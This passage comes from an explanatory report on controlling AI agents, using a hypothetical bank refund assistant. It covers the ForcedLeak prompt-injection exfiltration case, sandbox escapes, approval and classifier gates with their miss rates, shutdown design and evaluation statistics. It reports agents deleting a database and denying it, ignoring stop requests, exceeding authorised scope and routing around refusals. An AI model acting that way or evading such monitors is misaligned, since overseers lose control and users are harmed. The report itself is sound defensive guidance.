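Isolation is easy to get wrong, because one forgotten connection can let an agent out. In 2026, agents that several AI laboratories were testing reached real systems outside the tests because their isolation was incomplete. An organisation should therefore test a sandbox before putting an agent in it, by trying to reach a forbidden file and an outside server from within. It should repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

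Most agents need some network access, so organisations keep an allowlist of approved destinations. A flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, shows how such a list can fail. Researchers at the security firm Noma, who named the flaw ForcedLeak, began with the online forms that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a form, and Salesforce would store them with the other customer data. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the hidden instructions.

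Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the private data was sent out in a web request for an image, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce restricted such requests to a list of trusted sites, but one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. According to Salesforce Ben, Noma called the result a "trusted exfiltration channel".

The allowlist identified a destination by its domain name, which stayed the same when its ownership lapsed. The software applied the list correctly, but the list was out of date. According to Nudge Security's timeline, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce deployed its fix on 8 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, began blocking its agents from sending output to any address not on a trusted list.

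That fix still relies on a list that somebody has to maintain. An organisation should record who owns each listed domain, why the agent needs it and when its registration expires, and should remove entries the agent no longer uses. It should also check what each approved site can do with a request, since the approved site in EchoLeak passed requests on to other sites.

### Limits on loss, undo and shutdown

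Some harmful actions will pass every check, so the organisation also needs to limit the damage they can do. Suppose the trial has ended and the bank has removed the daily cap. A phrase that reliably gets the assistant to grant refunds spreads online, and ten customers a minute use it to recover a $35 fee. Each refund satisfies the remaining rules. If nobody notices for eight hours, the bank pays out $168,000. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the engine would stop granting refunds after 142 of them, or about 14 minutes.

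A rate limit, such as 20 refunds an hour, slows losses and gives staff time to notice them. Similar limits on computing power and tool calls protect against what the Five Eyes guidance calls sponge attacks, in which an attacker makes an agent do so much useless work that the system runs out of resources. These limits also stop an agent that keeps repeating a failed step by accident.

Undoing an agent's actions depends on preparation. Masad said that Replit had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and Lemkin did recover his data. But a backup is reliable only if the agent cannot delete it, and people should rely on the system's documentation, not the agent, to learn how to restore it. Undoing everything can also remove good work. Replit's rollback function affects the whole development environment, according to a description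 quoted by The Stack.

Some actions cannot be undone. The bank can reverse a credit to a customer's account, but it can't unsend an email, and it may never recover a transfer to another bank. A delay can make such actions reversible for a time. If the software holds outgoing transfers for an hour, staff can cancel a bad one before the money leaves. Customers have to wait longer, but until standards and testing methods improve, the Five Eyes agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive).

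Organisations also need a way to stop an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) includes mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents in its advice on oversight. The model may not follow a request to stop typed into the chat, so a dependable shutdown works from outside the agent. Staff block all the agent's calls at the policy engine, cancel its credentials and then end its processes. Ending only the main process may not be enough, because some agents start other agents, and the Five Eyes guidance warns that these are not always visible to the people in charge.

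Staff also have to deal with unfinished work. If they stop the bank's assistant while it is making a refund, someone has to check whether the customer received the money. The bank should practise a shutdown before it needs one, and have employees ready to answer the customers who were using the assistant.

### Do tight limits make an agent useless?

An agent is attractive because it can work out for itself how to do a task, and each restriction removes some of the ways it might succeed. When LeanGuard was tested on DTap, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, but the agents had permission only to read information, so any task that required changing it was bound to fail. On telecom tasks, which rarely required a change, the agents completed about 75% with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

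On τ²-bench, where the rules were written for the tasks, completion fell by only 1.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The loss therefore seems to depend less on how strict the limits are than on how well they fit the work. The organisation has to make them fit. LeanGuard's rules for three businesses took 583 lines of code, which people corrected after a tool drafted them with a language model's help.

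The way a refusal is handled also affects how useful the agent is. When LeanGuard only reported that a call was blocked, agents often tried the same call again, and they completed 68.9% of tasks. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, they made 27% fewer blocked calls and completed 70.9% of tasks. The increase in completed tasks could be due to chance, but Sohail and Haider also report that specific error messages helped their model correct its requests. In a separate experiment, Lean searched for corrected versions of 252 calls that LeanGuard had refused because of a wrong value, such as the payment method for a refund. It found an acceptable version of 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds.

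An organisation can also start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates, which is what the Five Eyes agencies recommend. The evidence takes longer to collect than many people expect. If an agent has made n requests and people found nothing wrong with any of them, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten faultless requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%. Taneja and Weber use this figure to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten approvals. The bank would need 299 faultless requests to show that the failure rate is below 1%. The formula also holds only if future requests resemble past ones, and an attacker can make sure they don't.

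For open-ended work such as programming, nobody can list the acceptable actions in advance. A sandbox suits this work better than detailed rules, because the agent can do almost anything to a copy of the code and the test data. Strict checks apply when its work moves from the sandbox to the live system. Lemkin's agent could have kept nearly all of its freedom under this arrangement.

The Five Eyes agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations evidently weigh the risks and benefits differently. The agencies support their advice with invented scenarios but give no measurements of how much harm it would prevent. Read literally, the advice would rule out the bank's assistant because it reads private account records, even though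 it handles small sums.

The agencies also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent. The bank's refund rule depends only on facts that ordinary software can look up. If the bank is willing to refund any fee that passes the checks, it could do so automatically, before the customer complains, and use the language model only to explain the refund.

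## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

If a refund request fails a check in the bank's policy engine, it goes to an employee. The employee is then the last control before the bank pays, and is useful only if he can tell a bad request from a good one and takes the trouble to do it.

People can oversee an agent before, during or after its actions. With approval, the software holds a tool call until a person permits it. With supervision, the agent works without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. With later review, the agent acts freely and a person then checks some or all of the records.

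Only approval reliably prevents irreversible harm, but the agent has to wait and somebody has to read every request. Supervision works only if the agent is slow enough to watch and stops when told. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Later review is the least burdensome and lets the reviewer look at a whole task at once, but it comes too late to stop a transfer that has left the bank.

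Approving an agent's action is also harder than reviewing a credit score, where an underwriter judges one bounded decision with the file in front of him. An employee who approves a tool call sees only one step of a plan, and earlier steps may have made that step harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives no sign that the file contains raw invoices.

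### Why people miss rare errors

Breeden's case against relying on human monitors rests on three effects from psychology. One is the vigilance decrement, which means that people get worse at spotting errors the longer they watch for them. He says a 1984 review by Parasuraman, which covered air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, found a steeper decline under heavy workloads.

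Another is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare. Breeden writes that both a 2013 study of airport screeners by Wolfe and colleagues and a 2015 study by See of people who inspected nuclear weapons parts found this effect.

The third is automation bias, or excessive trust in a system that has usually been right. Breeden's sources for this are weaker. For doctors he cites a web page by MedPro Group, and for drivers a newspaper article about crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

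None of this research was about AI agents, and Breeden quotes no miss rates from it. Watching for faults also differs from approving requests, because a request stops the agent until the reviewer responds. But the reviewer can respond without reading the request, so Breeden's argument still applies if reviewers start approving requests out of habit.

### What happens when agents ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%.

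A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer accepts 97%. Anthropic points out that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently willing to refuse something they can judge.

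Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. According to a summary on the personal site jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rose from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that some of these users may have just changed a default setting they disliked. The figures don't show whether the interruptions caught more mistakes than approval would have.

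A long run of approvals does not show that a user trusts the agent. Repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions.

To test whether people pay attention when approving actions, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it was promoting a mode that replaces manual approval. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

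Independent studies have found refusal rates that are higher but still far too low to be reassuring. The table covers only people who had to decide on every action and saw a short, plain description of it.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
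| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The refusal rate was lowest in Anthropic's test, where bad requests were rarest, as the prevalence effect would predict. But Yan's participants refused more often than those of Hossain and colleagues, although a smaller share of the requests they saw were bad. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether prevalence explains the refusal rates. Yan's bad requests, for instance, were milder. They were for actions beyond the task, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions, and some participants may have welcomed them. For example, 30 of the 34 allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight.

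People seem even less suspicious of an agent's work when nothing prompts them to judge it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong.

### 400 actions a day

Suppose the bank gives its payments staff an agent that looks up records, writes case notes, emails shops about disputed charges and transfers money. It proposes 400 actions a day, of which 2 are wrong. Over five days, a reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong actions would let one through, and a reviewer who catches 50% would let five through. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test, would let nearly nine through.

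Approving actions also takes time. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds per decision with a plain prompt and 33 seconds with the most informative one. At those speeds, 400 approvals a day would take 1.8 or 3.7 hours.

The bank could instead send the reviewer only the 20 actions that are irreversible or involve large sums, which would take 11 minutes at the slower speed. If errors are equally common among all actions, these 20 include one wrong action every ten days. The other 380, which nobody reviews, include 1.9 a day. More mistakes therefore get through, and the bank has to decide whether they matter less.

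Suppose a wrong action costs $5,000 if it is one of the 20 and $20 to correct if it is one of the 380.

| Actions reviewed | Share of errors caught | Wrong actions carried out per day | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 90% | 0.20 | $54 |
| All 400 | 50% | 1.00 | $269 |
| Only the 20 | 90% | 1.91 | $88 |
| Only the 20 | 50% | 1.95 | $288 |

Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, reviewing only the 20 selected actions instead of all 400 saves money only if it makes the reviewer more attentive. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors among the 20 saves more than one who reads all 400 and catches less than about 84%. The decline in Anthropic's test suggests that a shorter queue would help. But one action in 200 is wrong in both the 20 and the 400, so the prevalence effect remains.

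### Choosing which actions to send

The bank can sort actions by whether it can undo them and whom they affect. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these two properties to measure how much unnecessary access an agent's defences leave open. It gives a weight of 1 to reversible actions that affect only the user, such as reading a record, and 3 to those that affect someone else. Irreversible actions get 9 if they affect only the user and 27 if they affect other people or money. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but the order is a sensible place to start.

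The bank has to apply this test to an action's effect, not to the tool's name. The same tool can email a colleague or a stranger, but the bank can't take back account details sent to a stranger. A threshold on the value of each payment would miss small payments that add up to a large sum, so the agent still needs a daily cap.

A person shouldn't have to decide what a fixed rule can decide. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that uses rules first to block actions that must never be allowed, then to allow low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. For example, a transfer to an account on the bank's fraud list should never reach a reviewer, who might approve it.

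Letting users write such rules worked badly in Yan's study. Thirty-five participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. They then approved 67% of the bad requests they saw, compared with 40% among people who set no rules and reviewed every action individually. The two groups did not see exactly the same requests, because some rules had already allowed or blocked an action. Still, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of all bad actions, and did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting rules.

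### Letting a classifier approve the rest

The bank can use a classifier to check the 380 actions that no person reviews. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Read-only tools run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. A language model decides whether to approve other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

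This model, a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, where an attacker could have planted instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions it flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

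The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. The second check reduced this to 0.4%, but the whole system missed 17% of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Only 52 such actions were tested, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

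*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and examined 253 of the agent's changes. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the changes it should have blocked. More than a third of the changes were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier did not check. Among the 160 changes it did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so everyday error rates should be lower. But the results show a weakness in exempting project files, because an agent can often do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command.

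In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers blocked 13.6% of the planted commands they saw, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker evidence because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

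Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

If the bank's classifier had the error rates that Anthropic measured, it would flag about 1.6 harmless actions and 1.7 wrong ones among the agent's 400 each day. The bank could send these to an employee, who would get three or four requests a day. About half would be wrong, so wrong actions would no longer be rare among the requests. Breeden proposes a similar arrangement for checking messages. The classifier would still miss one wrong action every three days. At the rates that Ji and colleagues found for the actions their classifier checked, the employee would get about 127 false alarms a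 day, and 1.4 wrong actions a day would get through. A bank therefore has to measure the error rates on its own agent's work before it relies on such a classifier.

### What the reviewer needs to know

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better approval screen helps. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different screen, and gave each volunteer six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

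| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

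In the invoice example, the last screen quoted the user's restriction, stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and highlighted the steps that supported this statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further benefit of arranging it is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people. After adjustment, the rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each screen.

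A command can be hard to judge even if the screen shows it in full. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. In another 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because users had switched off the approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

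A poor approval prompt for the bank's payments agent would be "Allow transfer_funds?" A better one would be "Send $1,840 to an account ending 4417 at another bank. The account number comes from an email that arrived today and does not match the customer's records. The bank may be unable to recover this payment." This tells the reviewer what will happen, where the request came from and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing these details. A preview of the balance before and after the transfer would make a misplaced decimal point easier to notice.

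Like the policy engine, the software behind the approval screen should rely on the bank's systems and the log of tool calls, not on the agent's summary. If the amount or account changes after approval, the software has to require a new approval. If it can't trace where an account number came from, the screen should show that the source is unknown.

Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness, so adding more warnings does not necessarily help. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check. A permanent "AI can make mistakes" notice at the bottom of the screen does not interrupt the task and is not easy to check.

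The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to refuse. If his manager judges him by how many cases he closes, each refusal counts against him. A refusal must also have an effect. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. The bank's policy engine should therefore record what the reviewer refused and block other ways of doing it until somebody changes the decision.

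### Testing the reviewer

The bank cannot tell from its reviewer's approval rate how well he catches errors, and real errors are too rare to measure this quickly. If one wrong action appears among the 20 selected actions every ten days, collecting 30 examples would take 300 days, assuming somebody discovers the ones he missed.

Planted test cases are faster. Each day the software plants one bad request in the queue and makes sure approving it has no effect. If the reviewer catches 24 of 30, his estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. The planted requests also raise the share of bad requests from 0.5% to about 5%, which may make him more attentive if the prevalence effect applies here.

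The test cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes. Anthropic's testers faced clearly dangerous commands, but a payments reviewer is more likely to face a request with the correct amount and two digits swapped in the account number. The bank should also count how many legitimate requests the reviewer refuses, since someone who refused everything would catch every planted case. It should tell reviewers that tests occur, but not which requests are tests.

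If the catch rate is low, the bank can shorten the queue or improve the prompts and test again. If the rate stays low, the bank should stop counting approval as a control for that kind of action and remove the agent's permission to perform it.

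## How is a system tested when its inputs cannot be listed and its answers vary?

A bank tests a credit-scoring model on a held-out sample of, say, 10,000 past loans that the developers never used. It checks the model's scores against whether the borrowers repaid. If future applicants resemble past ones, this shows fairly well how the model will perform.

A million saved chats could not test the fee assistant in the same way. In each chat, the customer was responding to an employee or an earlier version of the assistant. If the new version asks a different question in its second message, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits, and the rest of the chat is useless as a test. Several replies may be equally good, so software cannot just compare the new reply with the old one. The same message can also produce different replies, so one good reply doesn't show that the next will be good.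 And the final message can be faultless even if the assistant looked up the wrong customer's account earlier in the chat.

The bank therefore has to stage new conversations and check what the assistant does in them. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends tests that fit the setting where a system will work and reflect how its real users behave.

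### Writing the scenarios

A scenario sets out what a customer wants, what the bank's records contain at the start and what they should contain at the end. Staff can write many scenarios from the refund policy by testing a case on each side of every limit. For the limit of one overdraft refund a year, they can write one scenario about a customer whose last refund was eleven months ago and another about a customer whose last refund was thirteen months ago. They can use past complaints to find situations that the policy doesn't mention, such as a customer who paid two fees on one day or one who mixes English and Spanish.

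In one scenario, a customer asks for a refund of a $35 fee she paid on Tuesday, having had an earlier fee refunded eleven months ago. If the assistant refuses, she will claim that a branch manager promised her the money. At the end, the ledger must show no new refund, the employees' queue must contain one new case, and the assistant must have told her that somebody will review it.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common failures but far too few to rule out rare ones (see the statistics below).

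### Customers played by a language model

Employees could play the customers, but the bank would need hundreds of conversations for every new version. A language model can play them instead. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which Agent-C's developers later used, has 115 tasks at a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. One model receives instructions, hidden from the agent, about whom to play and what to ask for, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation. In one task, customer Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the rules permit only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

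The simulated customer's instructions have to leave only one correct outcome, or a good agent could fail by chance. For example, if they didn't specify a payment method, the customer might choose a different one in each run. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with an early agent, then looked for ambiguities in every task that it rarely or never completed.

Simulated customers may still behave differently from real ones. For *VitaBench* (2025), another test with simulated users, two annotators read 100 conversations and gave the simulator an average of 9.48 out of 10 for following its instructions. But a simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still write more clearly than a customer who types "u took my money again". *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of agents.

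*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures the difference directly by replacing τ-bench's simulator with people and keeping the agent and the scoring the same. The bank can do the same by having employees play the customer in some of its scenarios. If the assistant does clearly worse with employees, the bank should not rely on the assistant's success rate with simulated customers.

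### Checking the outcome and the steps

After each conversation, code compares the database with the expected result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because this check leaves no room for subjective grading. AgentDojo checks its simulated accounts in the same way. In Mei Davis's case, the agent succeeds only if it returns the water bottle, refunds the right card and changes nothing else in the database. Its messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts she asked about. The check on the messages is crude, because a reply would pass even if it attached each amount to the wrong option.

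Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking the rules, for example by starting a return before the customer has confirmed it. Similarly, a bank's assistant may read another customer's account, or pay a refund and then cancel it, and still leave the balances as the scenario requires. The bank should therefore also check the log of tool calls. Code can search each log for calls that should never occur and for steps in the wrong order.

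### Attacks, and each control by itself

Scenarios cover the problems that staff can foresee, and red teaming looks for others. IMDA distinguishes open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any weakness, from targeted red teaming, in which they try to cause a particular harm. The bank might pair a fraud investigator, who knows how people talk their way into refunds, with a security specialist who knows the latest jailbreaks. The pair can also use an automated attack tool such as Gray Swan's Shade.

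IMDA includes harmless but confusing messages in red teaming. In late 2024, it ran an exercise with experts from nine Asian countries. They found that language models showed cultural bias in everyday use as well as under attack.

Red team testers choose their messages to cause failures, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often customers will get bad answers. The bank should add each successful attack to its permanent tests, along with reworded versions, since a fix may block only the original wording.

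Testing the finished system also doesn't show which control stopped an attack. IMDA suggests comparing an application's performance with and without a component. The bank can do this for every control, on a copy of the system that moves no real money. Suppose testers write 200 attacks that aim for a second refund and 200 legitimate requests, with these results:

| Controls switched on | Attacks that obtained a refund | Legitimate requests that failed |
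|---|---|---|
| None, just the model and its system prompt | 60 | 4 |
| Input screen | 21 | 9 |
| Policy engine | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 10 |

If the bank had tested only with both controls on, it would not have known that 21 attacks could get past the screen, which it would have to rely on if an update disconnected the policy engine. While the engine works, the screen adds no protection against this kind of attack and causes five more legitimate requests to fail. The bank may still need the screen for attacks that try to make the assistant write something harmful, which the engine cannot stop.

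The bank should also send forbidden refund requests straight to the policy engine. A model that resists most attacks rarely makes such requests, so conversations alone would hardly test the engine.

### What a faultless test proves

If the assistant completes 300 independent conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.99% at 95% confidence, by the same formula used for faultless refund requests. If the bank has 10,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about 100 failures a day. To show no more than one failure a day, the bank would need about 30,000 faultless test conversations. IMDA suggests a minimum of up to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, and a perfect score on 50 leaves an upper bound of 5.8%.

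IMDA gets a related calculation wrong. It repeats an earlier Singapore report's estimate that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. By the formula for repeated injection attempts, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of revealing such a failure, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 300 conversations are ten runs each of 30 scenarios, they cover only 30 different situations. In the worst case, where every run of a scenario gives the same result, the upper bound on the share of situations that go wrong is 9.5%. The staff who write the scenarios may also fail to anticipate a request that later causes trouble.

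This gives the bank another reason to enforce its most serious rules with software. It can test whether its policy engine refuses a $60 refund when the limit is $50 without running 30,000 conversations.

### How consistent is the agent?

Running the same scenario several times shows how consistent the assistant is. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

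Programmers often use a different measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is nearly 100%. Pass@k is useful when a developer can test eight versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only the result of her own conversation with the assistant.

To estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs, testers calculate

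C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result is the share of those choices that contain no failure. A task with nine successes in ten runs has a pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%, and one with ten successes has a pass^8 of 100%. Estimates for single tasks therefore jump around, but the average over many tasks is more stable.

Comparing the average success rate with pass^k shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, now an old model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had been 61% reliable on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Concentrated failures are easier for a bank to manage. If an assistant always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails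 at the tenth, the bank can send the tenth kind to an employee. The bank can't do this if the assistant fails unpredictably on 10% of requests of every kind.

Newer models complete more tasks. In the tests of Agent-C and LeanGuard described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a little over 70% of tasks on τ-bench without enforcement, as did five Qwen models on τ²-bench, its later version. The set-ups differ, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones. They also aren't pass^8 scores, so they don't show whether consistency has improved as much as average success.

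### Correcting a model judge

Code can check a ledger but not whether the assistant explained a fee clearly. For questions like this, testers commonly use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output.

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 of the assistant's answers and flags 100 as wrong. The bank cannot conclude that 10% are wrong, because the judge misses some errors and flags some good answers. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If t is the true error rate, then

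observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for t gives

t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. About 59 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 correct ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers graded by both people and the judge. People have to grade some of the answers the judge passed, because those include the errors it missed. The formula treats the human grades as correct, which is doubtful for subjective matters such as tone, where even experts disagree.

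A small calibration set leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people approved 200 answers and the judge passed 190 of them, its specificity is probably between 91% and 97%. Over that range, the corrected error rate in the example runs from about 1% to 8%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that published results typically give a single uncorrected number with no confidence interval.

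A judge's error rates can also differ between systems. Suppose the bank compares its present vendor model with a new one, and the judge flags 10% of the answers from each. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both models, but its specificity is 95% for the present model and 97% for the new one, the true error rates are 5.9% and 8.0%. The bank would think the models equally good when the new one is worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore says that testers must justify using one calibration for several models. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one look better.

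IMDA lists several other weaknesses. Judges can give longer answers higher scores, grade the same answer differently in different runs, and share the faults they are supposed to detect. A judge may also be biased towards a system built on its own model family. Leigh Bates of PwC, which sells judge-based testing, says the firm hasn't seen this bias in its own assessments. In the Korean financial test described earlier, the model judges often marked justified refusals as errors.

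A single accuracy figure can't show such patterns. *VitaBench* reports that its judge was 95% accurate on whole tasks, but using the correction formula requires knowing how the other 5% divides between missed errors and false alarms.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Most published tests are of models or research prototypes. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes an unusually large attempt to test products that organisations already used or intended to launch. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. The pilot began in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the US.

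The table shows 13 of the applications and the main things that the organisations wanted tested or that the testers examined.

| Organisation | Tester | Application | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | Advai | Scam and fact-checking service | Attacks that cause false verdicts or disrupt the service |
| Fourtitude | AIDX | Customer service chatbot | Content offensive to Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities |
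| Synapxe | AIDX | Health chatbot | Unsafe health content |
| ultra mAInds | AIDX, Aiquris | Company document search | General content safety |
| MIND Interview | Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Differences in outcome by sex and race |
| Changi Airport | Guardrails AI, PRISM Eval | Visitor chatbot | Harmful content, hallucinations and wrongful refusals |
| NCS | Parasoft | Coding assistant | Security and coding standards |
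| Standard Chartered | PwC | Drafts of emails to clients | Invented or contradictory statements |
| Unique | QuantPi | Investment research assistant | Whether its search finds the right text |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Amounts, dates and names in its case reports |
| Changi General Hospital | SoftServe | Summaries of medical reports | Extracted facts and follow-up advice |
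| Multinational insurer | Verify AI | Road safety chatbot | Answers to questions generated from its source document |
| High-tech manufacturer | Vulcan | Staff knowledge chatbot | Leaks of trade secrets or the system prompt |

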